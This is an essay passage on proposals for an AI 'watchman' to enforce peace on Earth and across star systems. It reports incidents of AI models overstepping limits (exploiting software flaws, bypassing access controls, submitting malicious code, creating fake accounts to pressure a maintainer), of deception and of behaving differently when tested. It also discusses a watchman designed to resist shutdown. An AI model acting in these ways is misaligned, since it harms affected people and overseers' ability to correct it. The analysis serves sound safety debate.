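METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how hard it would be to check a peacekeeping AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Rival governments would have stronger reasons for secrecy and suspicion. Chinese inspectors who saw enough to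 trust an American peacekeeping AI might also learn how to build their own.

The author finds an encouraging precedent for the document itself in the United States Constitution. The American states disagreed about slavery and representation but compromised because they all wanted a union. But enslaved people had no say in the compromise and suffered for it, and the union still fell into civil war. The author reluctantly considers a similar bargain, in which China joins because the rules exempt an invasion of Taiwan. More than 20 million people in Taiwan would then lose the watchman's protection so that others could have it.

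One commenter argued that countries now bargain knowing that war is the last resort, so if the watchman bans war, the outcome depends on what happens when they fail to agree. Suppose North and South both want an unclaimed asteroid worth 100. In a war, North would have a 70 per cent chance of winning it, and each side would suffer 10 in damage. North can therefore expect 60 from fighting and South 20, so North will reject any deal worth less than 60. If the watchman forbids war and lets nobody mine the asteroid until both sides agree, South can hold out for half. North would then get 50, less than it could expect from fighting, so it has a reason to oppose the watchman.

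A rule that gave North 65 and South 35 whenever they could not agree would leave both better off than war would. But they would need to agree on that rule before they built the AI. Existing property could serve as the starting point on Earth, but there is hardly any in space. The author wanted to leave such questions to wiser people later, but the commenter argues that the powers may refuse to sign until someone has answered them.

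Another commenter doubted that powerful states would accept the watchman as a judge. These states have rarely deferred to impartial human judges, although people with little stake in a dispute are easy to find. They could also already enforce promises by agreeing to attack anyone who broke them, and the commenter suspected that they don't because they don't know what they want to promise. An AI strong enough to enforce its rulings would not need states to keep deferring to it, but they would have to accept its authority at the beginning, knowing that they might never be able to revoke it.

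### Safe at first, and reversible later?

The author expects the watchman to keep the peace easily, because it would be by far the most capable AI and would make sure it stayed that way. This is plausible once the watchman is running, if it is really aligned. The period before then is more dangerous, because a country about to lose the ability to fight may decide to fight while it still can, for the reason Fearon gave. A commenter who had proposed a similar system expected a tense standoff in which each founder would be tempted to break away and seize a decisive advantage, so all of them would need constant monitoring.

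The author also claims that the plan locks in almost nothing, because the watchman would not decide how to divide the universe or how people should live. Countries could later form a world government, provided nobody forced them, and they would have much better AI advisers by then. But the author warns against naming the United States and China in the watchman's rules, which could leave them with special powers long after they stopped mattering, as if an old treaty still gave the Vatican great power.

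Several commenters thought the watchman was itself a lock-in. One called it "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism", since it would have to limit access to space, monitor AI training and watch for plots against itself. The proposed amendment rule supports their worry. The watchman would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims except through a procedure fixed in advance, and the author thinks it should require a consensus of the major powers. If five powers each independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a reform, all five would support it about a third of the time. With ten powers, the chance would fall to about a tenth. A power that benefited from a bad rule could block its repeal indefinitely.

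Vague rules would add to the watchman's influence. A commenter asked what the watchman should do if China sent police to Taiwan to make arrests, which Beijing would call law enforcement and Taipei would call an invasion. The commenter also asked about an ethnic group that tries to secede while its government is massacring it. The watchman's duty to prevent genocide covers the massacre, but someone still has to decide whether the new state's borders deserve protection.

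For such cases, the author suggests a panel of people, AIs or both, much like a court. The watchman could also predict what a particular panel would agree on, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power. The last method would favour China over Taiwan in the dispute where Taiwan most needed protection. A panel might be fairer, but the powers would fight over who sat on it.

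Propaganda is even harder to regulate. Another commenter imagined the United States or China ordering a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture, which could do enormous damage without violence. To forbid this, the watchman would have to decide which kinds of persuasion are legitimate, and a mistake could itself become a lock-in.

One reader asked why anyone who had solved alignment would build only a watchman AI instead of one that made people flourish. One answer follows from Nozick's argument for the framework. People who disagree about what a good life is can still agree that they do not want a nuclear war.

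### Dividing the job

The author offers several variants in case a single watchman AI proves impossible. If the United States and China could not trust the same AI, a Chinese AI could oversee America and its allies while an American AI oversaw the rest of the world. But if the American AI tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan, the Chinese AI might try to stop the American one. Peace would again depend on whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

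A commenter preferred watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to whichever one suited them. This would apply Nozick's filter to the watchmen, and a harsh watchman might lose its residents. The commenter accepted that some watchmen would let people develop AI and expand into space more freely, and saw this as protection against global tyranny. The arrangement is less attractive if one lax watchman fails to stop a plague that then spreads to every territory.

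Another variant gives separate AIs different tasks, such as detecting biological weapons, checking new AI systems and mediating between governments. Or one AI could decide what to do, a second could check that this was within the rules, and a third could carry it out. A virus detector that controlled no weapons could not conquer anybody. But as with the active shield, the checks would be weak if all the AIs came from the same model. A commenter argued that divided powers were necessary, citing research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. The commenter inferred that any watchman would have values beyond its job and so could not be politically neutral.

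An AI without weapons could try to keep the peace by diplomacy, but a determined invader could ignore it. The most cautious variant is a conventional treaty under which countries build stronger AI gradually and inspect one another's training methods. The author recommends this if AI progress is fairly smooth and people do not fully trust their AIs. Governments would keep control of force, so a misaligned AI would do less damage, but they would have no superhuman help in stopping a terrorist armed with a virus.

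### Do AI systems keep to their instructions?

Except for the treaty, these variants all rely on AIs that do their assigned job and nothing more. Today's general-purpose models often fail to do this.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond a request without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that Astra did worse than its predecessor in tests of staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. An AI that keeps the peace would need to do both.

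The tests did catch the problem before release, and OpenAI brought out a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. It would matter even more who decided whether a watchman had passed, because OpenAI could shelve Astra 6.1, but a finished watchman would resist being switched off unless the major powers consented.

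In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour by its Claude models. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, bypassed a fee or access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some cases involved American government websites, though Anthropic found little real-world harm.

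*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access during its internal evaluations. Nobody could do that to a watchman AI, because it has to act in the real world. Its restrictions would also be the communities' main protection from it. A ban on reading a monastery's private letters would be worthless if the watchman bypassed it to look for a virus.

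A test by the UK AI Security Institute produced more alarming conduct. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

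The institute then replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So an AI may understand a rule and still break it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave when they don't think they are being tested.

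Four other break-ins are weaker evidence. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models involved had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. A watchman that knew its situation might not make that mistake. Anthropic's trouble finding the incidents is more relevant. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some that had internet access, and it didn't find a break-in from January until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The founders of a watchman would need to notice a violation much sooner, while they could still do something about it.

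Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the British one to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That explanation is relevant to the 2025 proposal, which gives the watchman a narrow mandate in the hope that this will make it safe. An AI with a narrow goal may still be willing to use almost any means to achieve it. If it cared only about preventing plagues, it might break into every hospital's records, or imprison a biologist who had done nothing wrong.

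Despite such incidents, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing.

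A watchman's makers could not argue that it was too weak to do much harm, because they would want it to be able to defeat any army.

These cases don't show that a trustworthy watchman is impossible. They involved general-purpose models, some without their usual safeguards. A watchman's builders could spend years training and testing it for one job. The proposal also applies only after researchers have solved alignment, and they disagree about how far away that is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) thought most models of the time were pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to pursue the wrong goals and probably kill everyone.

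Even if researchers solved alignment, they would still need to know that they had succeeded. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on existing tests only because training taught it to do well on tests.

More testing would help only up to a point. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI oversteps its mandate in fewer than one in a million decisions, its makers would need about three million independent tests with no failures. The tests would have to resemble the decisions it would really face, and the AI would have to be unable to tell that they were tests. The most important decision is whether to obey its founders once they can no longer stop it, and they could not test that for real without taking the risk. Before two rival governments could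 reasonably trust it with that much power, they would need other evidence, such as a reliable way to read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

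## An AI watchman in every star system

Alexander gave up on his archipelago partly because Earth has no empty frontier, but space does. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who saw outer space as an endless opportunity to escape politics on Earth. Light takes about four years to reach us from the nearest star beyond the Sun, and about 2.5 million years from the Andromeda galaxy. Such distances might also make much of a minimal state's work unnecessary, because communities that far apart could perhaps leave one another alone without anyone making them.

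Lukas Finnveden gave one reason to think so in a comment on Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). To destroy something far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny spot, for example with a narrow laser beam, but the defender can keep moving the target at random. An attacker four light-years away sees where the target was four years ago, and the beam takes another four years to arrive, so the target has eight years to move. Finnveden was not very confident in this argument but put the chance that attackers would have the advantage in space below 50 per cent.

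The same distances make policing nearly impossible. If one galaxy conquered another, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would probably strengthen its own defences rather than go to war. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes sixteen times as long.

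### What one settlement could do to the others

Forethought argues that settlements would need a watchman even if none could conquer another, because a single settlement could still do enormous harm in three ways.

It could start a wasteful race for empty stars. Suppose North and South both want the same 100 stars. If both send slow probes that use little energy, they get 50 each. A fast fleet uses as much energy as 20 stars would supply, but it takes all 100 if the other side is slow, for a net gain of 80. If both send fast fleets, each gets 50 stars minus the 20 used, or 30. Each side does better with a fast fleet whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 instead of 50. Forethought admits that nobody knows how much energy such a race would waste. The race might also favour settlers who care only about acquiring more.

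A settlement could also set off a physical disaster that spreads to all the others, or create vast suffering inside its own borders, where nobody could stop it.

### Disasters that might spread between the stars

Stone, then a PhD student, tried to list the physical disasters that could threaten a civilisation. Nuclear war, volcanoes and asteroids threaten only one planet, and an exploding star threatens only its neighbourhood. A civilisation that had spread across the galaxy would survive these, but it might not survive a disaster that kept spreading.

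The most frightening danger on the list is *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if it isn't, an extreme concentration of energy might push a small region into a more stable state. The change would then spread outward at the speed of light, tearing apart all matter in its path. Nobody would see it coming, because its light would arrive no sooner than the change itself. Another possibility is *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone also fears self-replicating machines that travel from star to star and attack any civilisation they find.

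Stone guessed at a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible and a 20 per cent chance that strange matter is. For more speculative physics, such as time travel, Stone used 10 per cent throughout to express uncertainty, but said a conservative figure would be nearer 1 per cent. These numbers are little more than an admission of ignorance, and Stone suspects the list covers less than half of the real dangers.

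Finnveden objected that the figure for vacuum decay came from a survey about whether it can happen at all, and that the respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden answered with the example of a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, which physicists can describe but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter. Finnveden also thought that an advanced civilisation could spot and destroy hostile self-replicating machines before they became too strong.

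Stone has since moved some way towards the critics. In a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone expects defenders to have the advantage in space and puts the chance that galaxy-destroying dangers are real at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

### How small risks add up

Settling many planets would make humanity safer, because a disaster on one would spare the rest, but only up to a point. The philosopher Toby Ord showed this with a simple model in a comment on Stone's essay. Suppose each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle dead planets, so civilisation ends only if all the planets destroy themselves in the same century or one of them destroys all the others.

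| Planets | Chance that all destroy themselves | Chance that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | About 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | About 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | About 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 0.1% | About 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost none | 63% | About 63% |

The last row uses the same calculation as the thousand communities on Earth, here 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 0.63. In this model, six planets is the safest number, and each further settlement adds more danger than protection. With a million planets, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 1 in 22,000. Each planet would have to be a hundred times safer to reduce the total risk to 1 per cent per century. Ord also considered 100 billion settled star systems, where meeting the same target would require a risk of only about 1 in 10 trillion per system per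 century.

Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that such a disaster is possible. If physics rules it out, a million settlements are as safe as one. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a civilisation with the best possible technology could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. Suppose that, if it is possible, each of a million settlements has a one-in-a-million chance per century of doing it. The overall risk in the first century is then a quarter of 63 per cent, or about 16 per cent. More settlements or more time would push the risk towards 25 per cent but never above it, which is still terrible but not the near certainty that Stone described.

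The other assumption is that each settlement's chance of causing a disaster is independent of the others'. If they all ran on the same AI and always made the same decisions, either all of them would cause a disaster or none would, so the risk for a million settlements would be the same as for one. As the commenter OscarD noted, this safety would mean less variety. Stone's follow-up suggests a milder form of agreement, in which settlements could differ about everything else as long as they all came to believe that nobody should risk destroying the universe. But a single exception among a million settlements would be enough to cause a disaster.

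Uncertainty about physics matters less for wasteful races for territory and for suffering, because people could clearly cause both. Forethought thinks the chance of each is fairly independent from one star system to the next, so it considers some cases of both statistically certain among billions of galaxies.

### An earlier dispute about war in space

The philosopher Torres had made a bleaker prediction in the journal *Futures* in 2018. Torres expected settlers to evolve into many species with their own religions and politics, which would live in constant fear of one another and often fight. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, called this picture deeply flawed. It argued that aggression and territorial instincts come from natural selection, so minds that no longer reproduce biologically would probably lose them. This underestimates the problem, because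 North and South in the example above have no instincts and still race, since each loses by holding back.

The reply is more persuasive about weapons. Torres mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Tearing apart the stars of the Milky Way would take at least as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and it would take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare. But this calculation does not apply to vacuum decay, which would need only a trigger and then spread by itself. The reply dismisses that danger as speculation and proposes an "asteroid test" for such risks, under which a risk that people create is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk, which experts have traditionally put at about 1 in 100 million per year.

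This rule is sensible for one planet but fails for many planets. A risk of 1 in 100 million per year is one in a million per century, the figure in Ord's model. A million settlements could each just pass the asteroid test and together have a 63 per cent chance per century of destroying everything.

The reply also warned that Torres's argument would justify repressive control of people on Earth, since they too may diverge and fight. Similarly, if a small chance of disaster justifies having a watchman permanently supervise every star system, it is hard to explain why a small chance of a plague would not justify searching every home on Earth.

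### A copy on every ship

When Stone's essay appeared, Finnveden and another commenter, Buck, both expected people to solve the problem by sending AI monitors with the settlers. *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026), recommends that the United States and China jointly control AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supplement on space, published in July 2026, similarly suggests that every probe sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent watchman to stop the settlers from seizing resources that belong to others. Larsen and colleagues kept space out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario.

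Forethought turned this suggestion into a fuller proposal in August. People would first agree on a common code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. They might delay settlement until they understood most of the physics, so that they would know which dangers the watchman had to prevent. A slow probe that could not copy itself might travel without a watchman, but nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be to be dangerous.

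After arrival, the watchman would keep a decisive advantage over the settlers. It would monitor their industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or was too weak to interfere. It would let probes leave for other stars only if they carried a copy of it and obeyed the rules against racing, so every new system the settlers reached would also have a watchman. It would also audit how the settlers used their computers and other resources, but otherwise leave them to govern themselves.

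Settlers could also ask the watchman to enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to create the kind of happiness that Andy, in Andromeda, thinks most valuable, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheated, Earl would keep up his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. Watchmen at both ends could check that each man kept his promise. They might also collect taxes for projects such as defence against aliens.

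Finally, the watchmen would accept changes to their code from a legitimate authority, for instance after a universal vote or the discovery of a new danger. These updates would be slow to arrive. A settlement 50,000 light-years away would hear of a new danger 50,000 years after its discovery, and by then its own scientists might have found it too. Settlements that the expansion of the universe had carried far enough away would never hear of it. Updates would also create a weakness, because anyone who could forge one would control every watchman that received it.

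The code does not include the right to leave, which was central to Nozick's framework. A ruler who kept a million people captive in one star system would not cause suffering on an astronomical scale, so the watchman might do nothing.

### Who would own the stars

A watchman that protects property needs an answer to who owns what, which Nozick also left out of his argument for utopia. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people receive shares of space that they can sell, and the rich end up controlling much of it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this would create a permanent underclass, even if its members were rich by today's standards. The owner of a thousand galaxies might even live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one, because people living as computer programs could live as long as they had energy.

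The post proposes making the shares impossible to sell, or giving out only the nearest stars now and leaving the rest for later generations to divide. It compares tradable shares to the vouchers for state companies that ordinary Russians received after the Soviet Union collapsed and often quickly sold for little. The supplement considers similar safeguards, such as a waiting period before selling, or handing out a tenth of space now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. One reader pointed out that people might make copies of themselves to claim more in the later rounds.

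On Earth, an unfair division of property rarely lasts forever, because governments can tax the owners or buy them out, and people who own nothing can overthrow the government. A watchman with a decisive advantage in every star system would make revolution impossible. Whoever gained most from the first division could then keep their gains just by blocking changes to the code.

### Suffering that nobody outside can reach

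Strong defences protect torturers as well as peaceful monasteries. On Earth, neighbours can at least shelter a prisoner who escapes, but a simulated mind on a computer in another galaxy cannot escape and may not know that anywhere else exists. In another comment on Stone's essay, Aviel Parrack imagined outsiders going to war to stop endless torture and failing because defence was too strong. The better distance protects communities from conquest, the harder it is for outsiders to stop abuse inside them.

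Torres argued that, with so many beings in the universe, somebody somewhere would run simulations in which billions suffered. The reply in *Futures* objected that this ignores the happy simulations people would also run, which might outweigh the bad ones. That is possible if one is willing to add up happiness and suffering across different minds. But a happy simulation does nothing for someone trapped in a bad one, and a watchman could prevent torture without preventing the happy simulations.

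The two worst dangers are also connected. Stone thinks the most likely reason for anyone to destroy a galaxy deliberately is to end vast suffering in it, and even raises the possibility of leaving a way to destroy one in case the watchman fails to prevent the suffering. This exception would be very dangerous, since a fanatic who was wrong about the suffering could use it too.

A ban on suffering is much harder to enforce than a ban on launching probes. A probe that can approach the speed of light probably needs a large factory and a lot of energy, which the watchman could detect without knowing what anyone was thinking. A computer full of tortured minds may look just like one full of happy minds from the outside. To tell them apart, the watchman would have to examine the minds, including those of people who had moved to another star for privacy.

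The watchman would also need to know what suffering is. The supplement to *AI 2040* says that a superintelligence might have to think hard to define torture and slavery precisely. Would the code forbid a planet of wild animals that eat one another, or a painful religious initiation that the initiates later valued? In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader asked why AIs wise enough to answer such questions shouldn't settle the rest of moral philosophy before anyone signs a treaty about space. A co-author replied that people should leave most of these questions to AI, but agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult. If the AIs weren't good enough, every watchman might enforce the same mistake.

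### One design or many

Forethought concedes that identical watchmen would share any hidden fault. Using different designs would avoid this, but each additional design raises the chance that at least one is faulty.

Suppose each design has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious fault. If a million settlements use the same design, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all their watchmen fail. If the settlements are split evenly among ten designs, the chance that at least one design fails rises to about 1 per cent, but there is almost no chance that all ten do. The better choice depends on what happens when a watchman fails. If it becomes a tyrant over its own settlers, ten designs are safer, because a single fault would probably affect only a tenth of the settlements. If its failure lets someone trigger vacuum decay, one design is about ten times safer, because a single failure would kill everybody.

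Putting two different watchmen in each star system, so that a disaster would require both to fail, would probably not solve this. If one could overpower the other, the weaker one would be little protection against a fault in the stronger. If they were evenly matched, they might fight, and neither would have the decisive advantage that the proposal requires.

The watchmen would have to be extremely reliable in any case. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all settlements and the whole future, to be well below one. Keeping the chance of any failure to 1 per cent across a million settlements for a billion years would require each watchman to have a failure rate of about 1 in a quadrillion per century. No test could establish that, and today's AI systems break much simpler rules. Forethought hopes instead for backup systems, error correction and software with a mathematical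 proof like that of seL4. Such a proof requires an exact specification, which might be possible for a rule such as "let no probe leave without a copy of yourself", but nobody can yet write one for "prevent astronomical suffering".

### Before the first launch

Forethought concedes that its proposal is a lock-in. A long or rigid code could stop moral progress, while a short or flexible one would give settlers room to evade it or change it for the worse. Forethought argues that its plan may be close to the least lock-in that would prevent catastrophe. But it compares the plan with filling the universe with identical happy minds or letting a wise AI make every important decision, and these are so restrictive that almost any plan would seem free by comparison.

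Ord and Stone describe less drastic alternatives. Most star systems could contain only machines that gather energy, or people living in virtual worlds with no control over anything outside them. If triggering vacuum decay takes the energy of many stars, people could also limit how much each settlement may own. These limits would need enforcement too, but a watchman that only counted each settlement's stars could leave private life alone. Stone notes that several settlements might still combine their resources.

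Surveillance need not be equally strict for everything. Forethought would tolerate some tax evasion, but no experiments with vacuum decay. It also suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once the universe had expanded so much that nothing could travel between galaxies, and that most of the people who ever live might be born after that. According to one of Stone's commenters, our own group of galaxies will be cut off from the others only in 100 to 150 billion years. Even then, gravity would hold each galaxy's stars together, so with the watchmen off, one star system could destroy its neighbours, and no one would be left to stop a torturer.

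Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that the watchmen would enforce only the narrow code. But the option won't stay open indefinitely, because if a single country or company sent out fast, self-copying probes without a watchman, later ships might never catch them. Stone therefore wants to ban interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern it. To enforce the ban, someone on Earth would have to be strong enough to stop every launch, so the plan first requires a treaty or a watchman at home.

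## Persuasion, closed borders and members made to stay

Even if a watchman stopped every weapon and every unauthorised probe, communities could still change one another by talking. Nozick's framework lets missionaries persuade, so it would not forbid an AI in one town from talking most people in the next town out of their religion. The threatened town might respond by shutting out the rest of the world, or by making sure that its members never want to see it. Both the persuasion and the town's response could leave people with little real choice between communities, even if many still existed in name.

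### Four outcomes for a world of many cultures

Ramsahoye starts from a short 2020 essay by the economist Robin Hanson, who divided the design of a utopia into its garden (life inside), its wall (dealings with outsiders) and its world (the larger order around it). Hanson thought gardens vary too much to say much about in general, but that similar walls might suit very different utopias. Ramsahoye turns the garden and the wall into two variables. *Cultural integrity* is how well a community keeps its way of life as newcomers arrive and children grow up. *Membrane permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Combining the two variables gives four outcomes.

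| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Communities keep their cultures | Meta-dystopian enclosure: cultures last, but nobody can leave or hear from outside | Meta-utopian uplift: people can move between distinct communities |
| Communities lose their cultures | Cultural collapse: cultures decay, and nothing from outside can revive them | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

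Ramsahoye hopes for uplift but thinks today's world is closer to a meta-dystopia, partly because most people cannot move freely between countries.

A takeover could begin with force, if the winner of a race for AI imposed its language and beliefs and later generations grew up wanting them. It could also happen unintentionally, because some ideas spread better than others. Or everyone might freely adopt the same vision of a good society. Ramsahoye counts even this as a loss, since people would miss out on good ways of living that nobody had tried. In Nozick's model, one kind of community is enough if everybody wants it, so the model gives no reason to object.

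The two variables are less separate than they appear in the table. If a village of 300 admits 30 newcomers a year, it will have as many newcomers as original members after ten years, and its customs will survive only if the newcomers adopt them. The table also doesn't show differences between communities. When one culture takes over, most of the others dissolve, but it keeps its own way of life better than any other.

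### Why the same filter protects and traps

Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of Ramsahoye's article, describes a *symmetry problem*. A community can protect its culture by closing its borders and filtering what its members see, but these measures also trap members, suppress dissent and keep out ideas that might show the community it is wrong. Removing the measures exposes the culture to takeover. A central authority might impose filters, as Alexander's UniGov does with its media bans, or communities might adopt them one by one because those without filters do not last. Aggarwal concludes that a middle course requires selective defences, and that nobody yet knows whether people can make them.

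Suppose a village receives 10,000 messages a year from outside, of which 100 are manipulative. If its filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the rest, it stops 95 manipulative messages and 495 honest ones. The mistakes would probably not be random. A letter from a former member who is happy in the city could draw more people away than any propaganda, so elders who control the filter have a reason to classify it as manipulative.

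Letting each adult control her own filter would reduce this danger, since she could block missionaries without blocking them for her neighbours. It would not help children, whose parents would choose for them.

Another approach is to judge a message by its method instead of its conclusion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that people can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning. The letter from the city would pass this test. But in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, the researchers found that how often an AI used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A filter that removed those techniques might therefore do little to protect a culture.

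### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the model for about nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive ordinary model moved people almost 12 points towards its side. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective methods would move people 15.9 points, and would move those who started out opposed 26.5 points.

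Ramsahoye fears propaganda tailored to each person's psychology, but in these experiments tailoring added less than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. With special training, a small open model became at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so even a poor community might be able to build a highly persuasive model.

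AI can also persuade people more effectively than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and gave them paid preparation time and cash prizes. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly help. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A common code could impose a similar limit without censoring any opinion. The limit might make an AI only as persuasive as a skilled human in each conversation, but the AI could still hold a million conversations at once.

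Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, about 40 per cent of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 15,000 British adults and found that a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Similarly, it might be easier for an outside AI to get a village's doubters to leave than to create new doubters, though leaving home is a much bigger step than signing a petition.

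Opinions about policy are also easier to give up than a moral code. The closest evidence on values is a study by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate immoral acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a harsher or milder judgement. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for harshness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency, and the shifts lasted at least two weeks. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also reports shifts that lasted two weeks, although one of them had partly faded. The Hong Kong study was small, and its title overstates the result, because someone who judges a manager one point more harshly has not changed her moral outlook.

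These experiments fall far short of showing that an AI could take over a culture. The researchers mostly paid people to talk with a stranger about a single question. Afterwards the participants went back to the same friends, families and media, all of which help to sustain a religion or way of life. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would sit through long political conversations with an AI without being paid.

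But the experiments may understate what years of exposure could do. Suppose one conversation moves a person 10 points, and the effect fades at a steady rate, with 40 per cent left after a month. If effects added up, which nobody has shown, she would eventually stay about 17 points from where she started with monthly conversations, and about 50 points with weekly ones. *Talk2AI* (2026), an early attempt to study repeated exposure, collects conversations that 770 Italians held with AI over four rounds.

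If repetition matters this much, a community's own rulers may be more dangerous than a persuasive foreign AI, which has to reach people and compete with everyone else who talks to them. The rulers of a closed community could choose the AI that tutors every child every day, and block its rivals.

### Ramsahoye's remedies

Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation that would protect people's freedom to move between communities and found new ones. If a community suppressed its members' rights, the federation might intervene without violence. It would also promote defences against hostile persuasion and contain cultures that try to spread everywhere. If those defences proved too weak, Ramsahoye would exclude expansionist cultures from the arrangement or even eliminate them. Nozick's framework excludes only cultures that use force. Someone would have to decide which cultures were expansionist,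 and rivals might apply that label to any religion that was gaining converts.

A parliament of AIs, each modelling and arguing for one culture's values, would help settle disputes between cultures. The AIs could compare far more proposals than human delegates and might find compromises that people would miss. But members of a culture disagree. An AI representing a strict island would have to decide whether to argue for the elders who want a filter or for the teenager who wants to read what it blocks. Ramsahoye does not explain how the parliament would vote, or who would check that the AIs represented anyone faithfully.

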